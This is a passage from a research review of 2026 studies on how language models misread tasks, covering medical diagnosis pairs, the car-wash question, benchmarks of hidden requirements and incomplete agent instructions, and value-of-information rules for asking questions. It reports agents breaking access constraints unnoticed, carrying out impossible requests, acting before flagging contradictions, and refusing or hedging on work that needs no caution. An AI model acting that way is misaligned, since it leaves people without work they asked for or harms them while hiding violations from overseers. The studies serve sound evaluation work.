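Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built 5,383 pairs of cases from DDXPlus, a large set of computer-generated patients. The first case in each pair is a patient with one disease. To create the second, the researchers replaced only the findings that distinguish that disease from a close alternative, making the alternative the right diagnosis. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1%.

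The main measure, the trap rate, is the share of pairs in which a model gave the second patient the same diagnosis as the first, counting only pairs where it diagnosed the first patient correctly. The rate was 52% for GPT-5, 61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models learn stronger expectations, which make them more likely to overlook contrary evidence.

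Their own figures give limited support to that conclusion. One can work out what happened to the second patient in each of these pairs:

| Model | Repeated the first diagnosis | Found the new diagnosis | Gave some other diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 20% | 19% |

GPT-5 has a higher trap rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the two found the new diagnosis equally often because Claude made more mistakes of other kinds. Most of each model's errors fall on the one diagnosis that a person could have predicted, which is the clustering expected from misreading. But the researchers deliberately chose diseases that are hard to tell apart, and a model that poorly understood the difference between two such diseases would also tend to repeat the first diagnosis.

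Some evidence counts against that explanation. The researchers used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 as judges when building the test, and kept a pair of cases only if at least two of the three agreed that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. When tested, the same models still gave the old diagnosis for the altered case in roughly half the pairs whose first case they had solved. They could apparently recognise the right diagnosis when shown it. But agreeing with a proposed diagnosis is easier than finding it, so this control is weaker than a hint that identifies only the kind of case.

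Chen and colleagues also tested a remedy. Their system lists several candidate diagnoses, works out what evidence to expect from each, and checks the patient's story for it. Built on Qwen3-32B, it raised the share of pairs with both diagnoses correct from 12% to 24%. Most of the gain came from better diagnosis of the original case. When that diagnosis was correct, accuracy on the altered case rose only from 29% to 35%.

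Two studies from 2025 used exam-style questions instead of patients' stories. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduced mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions that pair a familiar cue with a fact that makes the usual response wrong. One describes a patient who takes blood thinners, which suggests a brain bleed, but who has no brain. Another involves a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 proposed repeating the measurement and falsely claimed that special cuffs can measure blood pressure on the forehead.

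On Kim and colleagues' medical questions, five physicians averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. Even the best models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, were overconfident. The researchers estimated confidence by asking each question 15 times with trivial changes to the patient's age and counting how often the answers agreed. Models often repeated the same wrong answer, which fits misreading better than random error. However, the researchers acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases, and that expert review doesn't prove the questions measure fixation on a familiar pattern.

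*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in questions from a standard medical test with "None of the other answers". The patient's case and the relevant medical facts stayed the same. On 68 questions that a clinician had checked, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini's from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 81% to 43%.

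Bedi and colleagues take the drops as a sign of pattern matching. The drops may also reflect a harder task, because a test-taker can no longer recognise the right answer and must rule out every option. Students might lose marks too, but the study had no human comparison. The two reasoning models lost the least, in contrast to the results on altered puzzles, possibly because reasoning about the patient leads to the correct treatment in both versions, and the model then only has to notice that it isn't on the list. With the infertile rabbits, longer reasoning gives the model more opportunities to revert to the familiar puzzle.

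### Whether the change looks like a typing error

A model that answers the original question may have made a sensible guess, since people do make typos and an altered riddle looks a lot like a mistyped one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people send a model the cowboy riddle, and 10 of them have changed the day on purpose. If 1 in 500 of the rest types "Monday" by accident, the model will receive about 20 accidental changes and 10 deliberate ones. Assuming a typo and giving the answer about the horse would then be right for about two-thirds of the people who send the altered riddle, but the experiment counts that answer as a failure.

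The argument weakens as the change gets larger. Someone who meant to write that three girls share one umbrella would hardly ever write that they have three umbrellas on a rainy walk, and nobody types "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" by accident.

To test the objection that suspected typos caused the errors, Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B, in three different wordings, that the problem contained no typographical errors and that it should follow the instructions. Accuracy rose from 30% to between 36% and 43% on the altered AIME problems, and from 31% to between 32% and 41% on the altered MATH500 problems. Many errors remained, which suggests that suspected typos were not the only cause. But the best AIME result matched the 43% that the model scored with reasoning off, so distrust of the question could explain much of the harm that reasoning did on those problems. The test can't settle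 this, because telling the model to follow the instructions could have raised accuracy without changing whether it suspected typos. Some of the problems were also faulty, which gave the model a good reason to distrust them.

Errors on the medical cases are harder to explain by models suspecting a typo, because a patient's story in *MedEinst* is not a famous text that someone might misquote, and its altered findings fit a real disease. When models solved the first case in a pair, they repeated the more familiar diagnosis on the altered case about half the time.

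Fascendini and colleagues answer a related objection, that it is rational for models to treat anything shaped like a riddle as a riddle when nearly all such texts in training had a trick. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the content calls for a trick. This fairly describes the models' behavior, but it doesn't show that the habit works badly in ordinary use.

Even when a typo is the most likely explanation, a model shouldn't correct it silently. It could answer the question as written and add that the well-known version has a different answer. The riddle experiment left little room for this, because its instructions were to give one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. A better test would let models point out a possible typo, then count how often they answer the well-known version without saying so.

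### How much the scores say about everyday use

The failure rates in these experiments apply to problems that researchers chose because they might mislead a model. Chen and colleagues, for example, started with 226,814 computer-generated patients and kept only those whose two leading diagnoses were almost equally probable. To estimate how often a model misreads real requests, one also needs to know how many of those requests contain such problems, which none of the studies measures. A model that fails half of such problems will misread 0.5% of all requests in this way if they make up 1 in 100 requests, but only 0.005% if they make up 1 in 10,000.

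Real exceptions could be harder to catch than altered riddles, because a riddle contains the decisive word, whereas the agent that renamed the database column would have had to look in the query log. They could also be easier to catch, because a real request often comes with other signs that something is unusual, and a model can ask a question before it acts.

Later models also may not fail at the same rate. The newest models in the riddle study date from early 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed only a small drop. However, better scores on the same questions would be hard to interpret. Fascendini and colleagues published all 30 pairs with their answers, so a later model may have seen the altered cowboy riddle in training as well as the original. Researchers would need to write new alterations to tell whether such a model had learned to read the question or had only memorized a second answer.

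## Experiments with everyday questions that hide a requirement

An everyday request often leaves the decisive fact unstated, whereas an altered riddle states it. A question that spread on social media in February 2026 led several researchers to test how models handle unstated requirements.

### The car-wash question

Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there, but most chatbots recommended walking. Li and colleagues trace the question to a post of 15 February on the social network Mastodon, but it was already popular by then. On 13 February, the Taiwanese news site ETtoday reported that a screenshot on X had made it famous worldwide (柯, 2026, *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？*).

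The question makes a good test because it takes no specialist knowledge and the wrong answer is predictable. The short distance makes it look like an ordinary question about whether a trip is worth driving, and the answer to those is usually to walk. But the question includes the purpose of the trip, so the right answer is to drive unless the car is already at the car wash. Some people still defended the models by calling the question unclear, according to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge*.

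*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes an experiment Wunderlich ran for Opper, a company that provides access to many AI models through one service. Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times. Five models answered correctly every time, 33 never did, and the other 15 varied. A survey platform gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% correctly chose driving. Many people therefore make this mistake too, at least when they answer quickly.

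Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the car wash question with a distance of 100 meters, and the model recommended walking in all 20 trials. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20. The corrections show that the model had the information that a car wash needs a car, but not that it could have found the requirement unaided, because the follow-up question nearly gives the answer away.

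In an interview with IBM, the scientist Chris Hay said that the models that fail are typically small or have reasoning switched off. Wunderlich's results partly support this. Grok 4.1 was right in eight of ten runs with reasoning and in none without it, but Kimi K2 Thinking, also a reasoning model, was right only twice.

Some of the right answers were given for reasons that had nothing to do with the car. In a first single run, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving. It argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-meter drive. In the ten later runs, it made the same argument but recommended walking every time. A score based only on final answers would still count the first run as correct.

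### How much weight the requirement gets

Li and colleagues first measured how strongly seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lean towards each answer. They had each model give its final answer immediately, and compared the probabilities of the two words:

$$s=\log P(\text{walk})-\log P(\text{drive})$$

A score above zero favors walking. The experiment covered 14 distances between 10 meters and 100 kilometers, both for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. Driving to the car wash is right at any distance, so if a model applied the requirement as a rule, its car wash score should stay below zero and should not vary with distance.

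None of the seven models did this. Each model's score for the car wash fell with distance much as its score for the coffee shop did, but it started lower. Six favored walking at 100 meters and switched to driving only at distances between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

At a distance of 10 meters, Qwen3-32B scores 8.4 for the coffee shop, which means odds of about 4,400 to 1 in favor of walking. For the car wash it scores 4.9, or about 130 to 1. The need to bring the car cuts the odds by a factor of 33, but the preference for walking short distances is much stronger than this effect.

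GPT-OSS-120B scores 0.9 for coffee, only about 2.5 to 1 in favor of walking, and −2.1 for the car wash, or 8 to 1 in favor of driving. The requirement changes its odds by a factor of 20, less than for Qwen3-32B, but the model still gives the right answer because it favored walking only weakly to begin with. In terms of Bayes' rule, both models treat the requirement as one more piece of evidence, when it should decide the answer on its own.

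These scores describe a model's immediate answer, which can differ from what it would write after reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six wordings of the car-wash question that Li and colleagues scored, but it recommended driving in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs. Li and colleagues also give some weight to how closely the two curves correlate. The fact that the car-wash curve falls with distance at all is stronger evidence, because any two curves that fall with distance will correlate fairly well.

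Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with a gas station and a tire shop. The tire-shop question is a doubtful test because it counts driving on a flat tire as correct, while the researchers elsewhere list that as an action that can't work. In another experiment, they varied the price at a cheaper shop that didn't offer the needed service. Five of six models chose the right shop at every price. So a requirement that only shifts the odds can still produce reliable answers if the shift is large enough.

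### Which requirements models miss

To find out how common the error is, Li and colleagues wrote a 500-question benchmark called HOB and tested 14 models on it. In 142 of the questions, a tempting feature such as a short distance or a low price points to an action that an unstated requirement rules out. The requirements are of five kinds:

| Kind of requirement | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
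| An object must be at the destination | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| A step or opening time matters | The store is closed | 81.7% |
| The place must offer the service | A gas station doesn't repair tires | 83.9% |
| The means must be able to do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition must hold | A car with a flat tire isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |

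Accuracy was lowest, by a wide margin, on questions like the car wash. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% on them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60.0%, although Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 91.1%. Accuracy was also higher when the misleading cue was weaker. In 19 scenarios, the cue came in three strengths, such as a car wash 50 meters, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest cue to 76.1% with the middle one and 84.3% with the weakest.

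Part of the gap between kinds of question may come from the misleading cue rather than the hidden requirement. In the questions about an object's presence, the cue is always a short distance or a quicker method, never a low price, and short distances misled models more than any other cue.

A larger problem is that the requirement applies in all 142 questions, so a model could get every one right by always picking the cautious action, the one that works even if there is a hidden requirement. HOB does include versions without the requirement, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on them. But those versions differ in length from the originals by ten words on average, so other changes in the wording could explain the drop.

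### Right answers from a cautious habit

Li and colleagues therefore built a stricter test of 100 minimal pairs, called CORE-100. In one pair, replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp changes which of two actions is sensible. Five people rated each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the best action in each version. Ten models then chose between the two actions seven times per version.

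The main measure is selectivity, which is how much more often a model chooses the cautious action when the requirement applies than when it doesn't:

$$S=p_A-p_R$$

Here *p*<sub>A</sub> is the rate of cautious choices when the requirement applies, and *p*<sub>R</sub> is the rate when the researchers have removed it. GPT-5.4 chose the cautious action 92% of the time when it was needed and 31% of the time when it wasn't, so its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. A model that is cautious every time has *p*<sub>A</sub> = *p*<sub>R</sub> = 1 and a selectivity of 0.

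One can turn this into a balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions:

$$\frac{p_A+(1-p_R)}{2}=\frac{1+S}{2}$$

For GPT-5.4, this average is (0.92 + 0.69)/2, or 0.805. A test that included only questions where the requirement applies would give a score of 0.92, about 0.11 too high. It would also overstate the score of any model that is needlessly cautious more often than it misses a requirement, as all ten models were.

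| | Cautious when needed | Cautious when not needed | Selectivity | Pairs answered cautiously both times | Pairs where it missed the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 29 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 39 | 19 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | – | – |

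(The last two columns go by the model's most common answer to each version.)

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on ordinary accuracy but fourth on selectivity. It never missed a requirement, but in 19 of the 100 pairs it acted as if a requirement applied when it didn't. These errors look systematic rather than random, because they hardly varied between runs. Opus was right in all seven attempts on 95% of the versions it saw, and wrong nearly every time on most of the rest.

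Selectivity counts both kinds of error equally, but one is usually worse than the other. Someone told to walk to the car wash can't get their car washed, while someone told to drive 50 meters there for a gift card still gets the card. A company choosing a model might reasonably prefer a needlessly cautious one. Counting both errors is still useful because a cautious habit protects only against the requirements it covers, whereas a model that identifies requirements might also catch unusual ones.

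Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the human raters, who scored 0.867. That human score is too high to be a fair benchmark, because the same ratings decided which pairs entered the test, and the researchers dropped scenarios on which people disagreed. If four of five raters must agree on each version, *p*<sub>A</sub> is at least 0.8 and *p*<sub>R</sub> at most 0.2, so selectivity is at least 0.6. The raters were also trained and paid by the hour. The people in Wunderlich's survey, who answered quickly and had no training, did much worse on the car-wash question.

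Models still missed some requirements, mostly that an object be present. In the 16 pairs that tested this, the ten models chose the cautious action 73% of the time when it was needed, compared with 92% or more for every other kind of requirement. GPT-5.4 did so 47% of the time on these pairs and made no such mistakes on the rest. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models chose driving 46% of the time on average. But four of the ten models, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored at least 96% on these pairs. Opus had already passed Wunderlich's test within days of the question spreading, too soon to have learned the answer in training.

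Models that had missed the requirement did better when the question stated it. Li and colleagues added a clause giving the relevant fact, for example that the couch is far too heavy to carry, without naming the right action. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%. An irrelevant clause of similar length, about the color of the couch's cover, made almost no difference. This experiment comes close to separating misreading from a lack of ability, since the models could use the fact once it was stated.

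Li and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of the models' answers, and found that its accuracy depended on its instructions. When the instructions described the requirement from the original version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the altered versions as wrong. With neutral instructions, it graded them all correctly. Researchers who use a language model as a grader can therefore overcount errors.

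### Requests that nobody could carry out

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied requests that are impossible but look like ordinary planning problems. In one, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand using an open funnel, and the user asks how many trips this will take and what they will cost. The sand would run out of the bottom. Wu and colleagues use the term "salience bias" for the tendency to work with prominent details, such as numbers, and overlook what the task requires.

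Their benchmark has 1,145 such requests with an average of six numbers each. A model passes if it points out the problem and declines to calculate. Claude Opus 4.7 passed most often, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%, and eight of the twelve models scored below 30%. Models also passed less often on requests with more numbers. This could be partly because those requests are harder in other ways, although the trend held within each of the four types of impossibility in the test.

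These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues had the requests rewritten until strong models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, failed them, and kept the versions that worked best. Opus 4.7 also did the rewriting and the grading during construction, so its score is hard to compare with the others.

In many of the failures, the model understood the task but chose a poor response to it. A model might say that sand will fall through a funnel, for example, and then plan the trips anyway. In 44.0% of its responses, GLM-5.1 noticed the impossibility early and went ahead. It noticed early in 71.1% of its responses overall, so it went ahead in 62% of the cases where it noticed early. The same calculation gives 20% for Opus 4.7. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognizing a problem, but that figure leaves out the cases where it recognized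 the problem and refused.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the failures come from suppressed knowledge rather than missing knowledge. They took the requests that four models had recognized as impossible but had carried out anyway, removed the story and the numbers, and asked only whether the central action was feasible. The models then answered correctly more than 90% of the time. But this result is unsurprising, because the models had already recognized the problem in these requests. The experiment didn't include the cases where a model had missed the problem altogether, which matter most for task misclassification.

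### Prompts that make a model state the task

If a model fails because its reasoning leaves out what the task requires, it might help to make it write this down first. Jo tried STAR (situation, task, action, result), a technique that job candidates use to structure their answers. When instructed to work through these four steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 to 17 correct answers out of 20 on the car-wash question. When told instead that the user's car was parked in the driveway at home, it gave 6 correct answers.

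Whether the model answers correctly appears to depend on the second step. The model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. This fits the idea that the model misreads the task at the start and then reasons sensibly from that misreading. It doesn't prove it, since a model that already leaned towards driving would also tend to describe the task in terms of the car.

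The remedy can fail inside a longer prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, repeated the experiment on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The short STAR prompt produced 100 correct answers out of 100. Jo then put the same four steps inside the instructions of a real interview-coaching app, which run to more than 60 lines. The model got 0 of 20 right with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo didn't test the new model without STAR, so it is unclear how much of the perfect score came from the prompt rather than the newer model.

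Jo's explanation is that the app's instructions, which include "Lead with specifics", make the model give its conclusion before it reasons. In a separate trial, the model first gave the short answer "walk", then worked through the four steps, identified the need for the car to be there, and ended by recommending driving. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) studies the same kind of early commitment inside an open-weight model.

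The results of the main experiment fit this explanation less well. If the model had reasoned properly after a hasty answer, some of its responses should have mentioned that the car needs to be there. With the first profile, none of the 20 did. The app's instructions also call for answers of 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps. Jo didn't remove the instructions one at a time to see which one caused the wrong answers. With the second profile, only two of the six correct answers mentioned the requirement, so some may have been right for other reasons.

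Wu and colleagues had more success with an instruction to first check whether a request can be carried out with the tools and conditions it describes. GLM-5.1's pass rate rose from 25.9% to 57.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. But every request in their test is impossible, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The gains could come from better judgment or from a greater tendency to refuse any request.

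Li and colleagues ran an experiment that can tell these apart. They told four models to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps and resources. They registered the twelve resulting comparisons before collecting the data. Only one showed a gain in selectivity that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. It was a small gain of 0.041, for DeepSeek R1 when told to break down the goal. Six of the twelve estimates were negative.

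Asking a model to list conditions can seem to help more than it does. On HOB, it raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the minimal pairs, it raised the model's rate of cautious choices by less than half a point when caution was needed and by five points when it wasn't. Without this instruction, GPT-5.4 missed about half of the requirements about an object's presence, so it had room to improve, but listing conditions barely helped with those. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the main resource in the question was unavailable, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53, because its rate of needless caution rose from 12% to 43%.

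This test may understate what such prompts can do, because its format required the answer on the first line. A model that doesn't reason before its visible reply would have to choose an answer before listing any conditions, and Jo blames that order for the failures in the interview app. DeepSeek R1, the only model with a clear gain, does reason before replying. But GPT-OSS-120B does too, and breaking down the goal lowered its selectivity by 0.056, though that drop wasn't statistically significant after the correction.

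## Experiments with incomplete or ambiguous instructions

Common sense is enough to work out what the user needs in the car-wash question, but other instructions remain ambiguous even when read carefully. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to send a report to the team, which does not specify the team or whether to use email or chat.

An agent can easily treat this request as a clear one. Suppose most reports in the company go to the finance team. The agent looks up finance's address, sends the report, and tells the user that it has sent the report to the team. It never considered whether the user meant sales, so it saw no reason to ask, and its closing message doesn't mention that there was a choice. Even if finance turns out to be right, the agent has mistaken an ambiguous task for a routine one.

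Vague wording seems to make agents mistake an ambiguous task for a routine one more often than a missing detail does. Pu and colleagues either deleted a detail from the instructions or replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file". The vague phrases often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas deletions sometimes let them recognize that something was missing. This may be because people usually write "the file" when the reader already knows which file they mean.

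### Gaps in the goal, the context and the constraints

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separately tests gaps in three kinds of information: the goal, or the result the user wants; the context needed to produce it, such as which data source to trust; and the constraints on what the agent may do along the way. The researchers adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and summarizing access logs. They gave each task full instructions and six degraded versions, each with one kind of information either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the full instructions ask for the number of lines in a file. The ambiguous-goal version asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the missing-goal version gives only the file's location.

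The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3. Each ran in four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools and manage its input. Each model attempted every version three times in each harness, for a total of 20,160 runs, and nobody answered the agents' questions. The researchers checked whether the agent completed the work and, separately, whether it obeyed the constraints in the full instructions, including any it had not been given.

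| Instructions | Completed the work | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
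| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

When the goal was unclear, most runs didn't complete the task, partly because the experiment accepted only a line count, which nobody could infer from "a suitable summary". The rate of questions is more informative about the agents. They asked more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous, which fits what Pu and colleagues saw with vague phrases. Even so, agents asked nothing in two-thirds of the missing-goal runs.

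Agents used 69% more tokens with ambiguous context than with full instructions, perhaps because they were comparing possible sources.

When the instructions omitted a constraint, agents completed the work about as often as with full instructions, but every run that completed it broke a constraint. That result makes the agents look more careless than they were. In a meeting-scheduling task, the full instructions forbid opening protected profiles, and the descriptions of the restricted tools say those tools aren't needed. The missing-constraint version removes the ban and the warnings and tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that appears useful, so an agent that opened the readiness profile was following its instructions.

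The ambiguous-constraint version of this task is a somewhat fairer test because it still forbids clearly secret material, though it also describes the restricted tools as part of the submission process. Across all tasks with an ambiguous constraint, 53% of completed runs broke a constraint.

### Why a missing constraint is hard to notice

A user may notice a missing goal, which tends to stall the work, or missing context, which leads to extra searching. A missing constraint is harder to notice. The agent can finish without it, and the result looks right because the constraint concerns how the agent does the work, which the output doesn't show.

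In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote twelve reports on access logs, six with full instructions and six with an ambiguous constraint. All twelve reports were byte-for-byte identical, so they did not show that the agent had broken the access rules in five of the runs. It asked no questions in any of them.

Finishing a job shows little about whether the agent broke a constraint missing from its instructions, just as the web shop's passing tests showed little about outside programs. To find the violation, someone has to know the missing rule and check a log of the agent's actions against it.

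Answering the agents' questions would have helped only to a limited extent, because they asked so few. To estimate the benefit, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result under full instructions. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when a constraint was missing. These estimates are generous, because the substitution ignores any violation that came before the question.

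The harness affected how often agents asked questions. Agents in the NullClaw harness did so in 26.6% of the degraded runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. A low rate of questions therefore may not be due to the model alone.

### Long tasks with a user who answers

Pu and colleagues let agents ask a simulated user for missing information. They took tasks that need dozens to hundreds of steps and removed one or two pieces of information from the instructions. They then used trial runs to classify each gap as "outcome-critical" if agents always failed, "divergent" if results varied, or "benign" if agents reliably inferred the missing detail. The final set has 285 incomplete tasks from three existing benchmarks. A language model played the user and answered only questions about the missing information.

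These are the results on 100 tool-use tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Model | Full instructions | Incomplete, nobody to ask | Incomplete, with a user | Attempts that included a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
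| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The initial drop is largely a result of selection, because the researchers chose tasks that the first three models could solve, and agents had always failed half of the incomplete versions in the trial runs. The recovery is more informative. Every model regained at least 21 points when it could ask the user questions, but none returned to its original score, even though the user could supply all the missing information.

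A model that readily asks questions in one setting may not in another. On software repair, Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts and solved no more tasks than the 79% it had solved without a user. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 69% without a user to 91% with one. Sonnet solved more tasks without a user, so it may have been better at inferring the missing details from the code.

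The constraint gaps in this study were mostly missing thresholds and methods, such as whether "top customers" means those who spend the most or those who order most often. A wrong guess produces a wrong result, which the tests can catch. On the tool-use tasks with this kind of gap, Opus 4.5's score rose from 37% to 78% when it could ask questions. The constraints in AM-Bench were mostly limits on access, which an agent can break and still produce the right result.

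GPT-5.2 asked questions readily, but some were needless. Among attempts with at least one question, a language model judge found needless questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Gemini more often asked too little, in 31% of such attempts compared with 21% for GPT-5.2.

Another experiment found diminishing returns from extra questions. The researchers ran Sonnet 4.5 on the tool-use tasks with different descriptions of the user and measured how many intermediate goals it reached. The model asked 124 questions in 300 attempts when told that the user was a busy executive, and scored 16.7 points higher than when it worked alone. It asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points with no description of the user, and asked 266 and gained 25.6 when told that the user was waiting to answer. The first 62 extra questions added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added only 2.3. Even when the gap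 was benign and the user was busy, the model asked about one question in every five attempts.

### Knowing when not to act

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 minimal pairs of tasks in simulated computer environments. The agent should carry out one version of each task, but the other contains a single change that means it should refuse or ask instead. The change might remove a necessary detail, make two records contradict each other, or break a tool. To penalize needless caution as well as missed problems, an agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always asks scores zero.

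Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 59.5% and 59.4% of pairs, compared with an average of 45.7%. Models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% when they should have held back. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.5% on acting and 65.4% on holding back, while Opus 4.7 scored 76.5% and 79.0%. Attempting a task and getting it wrong also lowers the acting score, so Opus's lower score doesn't show that it asked more needless questions.

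The models' average pass rate was about 51% when a detail was missing and 39% when the requested action was ambiguous. This is further evidence that ambiguous wording is harder to catch than an omission.

Many agents failed to stop even after they had seen evidence of a problem. Where the problem became apparent only during the work, 74% of the failures to stop came after a tool had returned the evidence. In one task, seven models pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other only after cancelling the flight, when it was too late to save the reservation.

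### When a question is worth asking

Decision theory offers a rule for these choices: ask when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of interrupting. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models. Let *V*(*b*) be the expected value of the best available action given the agent's beliefs *b*, and let *b*<sub>y</sub> be its beliefs after hearing answer *y*. The value of a question *q* is

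$$\text{VoI}(q)=\sum_{y}p(y)\,V(b_y)-V(b)$$

The agent asks a question when the value of the answer is greater than *c*, the cost of asking. An answer that wouldn't change what the agent does has no value under this rule, as *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states explicitly.

Suppose the agent with the report thinks there is a 20% chance that the user means sales rather than finance. Sending it to the wrong team would cost the user 60 minutes, and a question would cost 5 minutes. Acting now has an expected loss of 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes. If the answer would settle the matter, the question is worth 12 minutes and the agent should ask. Changing the numbers changes the decision:

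| Agent's estimate that it has the wrong team | Cost of a mistake | Value of asking | Cost of asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 minutes | 12 minutes | 5 minutes | Ask |
| 5% | 60 minutes | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | Proceed |
| 5% | 600 minutes | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | Ask |
| 0% | 600 minutes | 0 minutes | 5 minutes | Proceed |

The third row might describe a confidential report. The rule requires more caution when a mistake would do more harm, but the models that Liu and colleagues tested were barely more cautious in such cases. Among tasks where they should have abstained, they refused or asked a question in 63.0% of those that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 62.0% of those that only involved providing information.

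The last row describes an agent that hasn't noticed the choice. Under the rule, this agent proceeds however serious the mistake would be, because the rule depends on the agent's own doubt. The rule can only stop an agent from ignoring doubts it already has.

In tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Dong and colleagues found that the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The tasks included guessing an animal from a list of 100 and diagnosing one of 15 diseases. A fixed list of candidates shows from the start that there is something to find out, so these tasks don't test whether the agent would notice missing information without such a cue. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the same rule to several possible questions and actions at once, and penalizes messages only when they exceed a word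 limit.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, June 2026) describes a related method that trains a small second model to monitor an agent's tool calls and ask the user better questions. During training, the reward for a question is how much the user's answer raises the probability the second model assigns to the user's true goal. The reward is zero for asking nothing and can be negative for a distracting question. It doesn't include the burden of interrupting the user, so the method implements only part of the rule.

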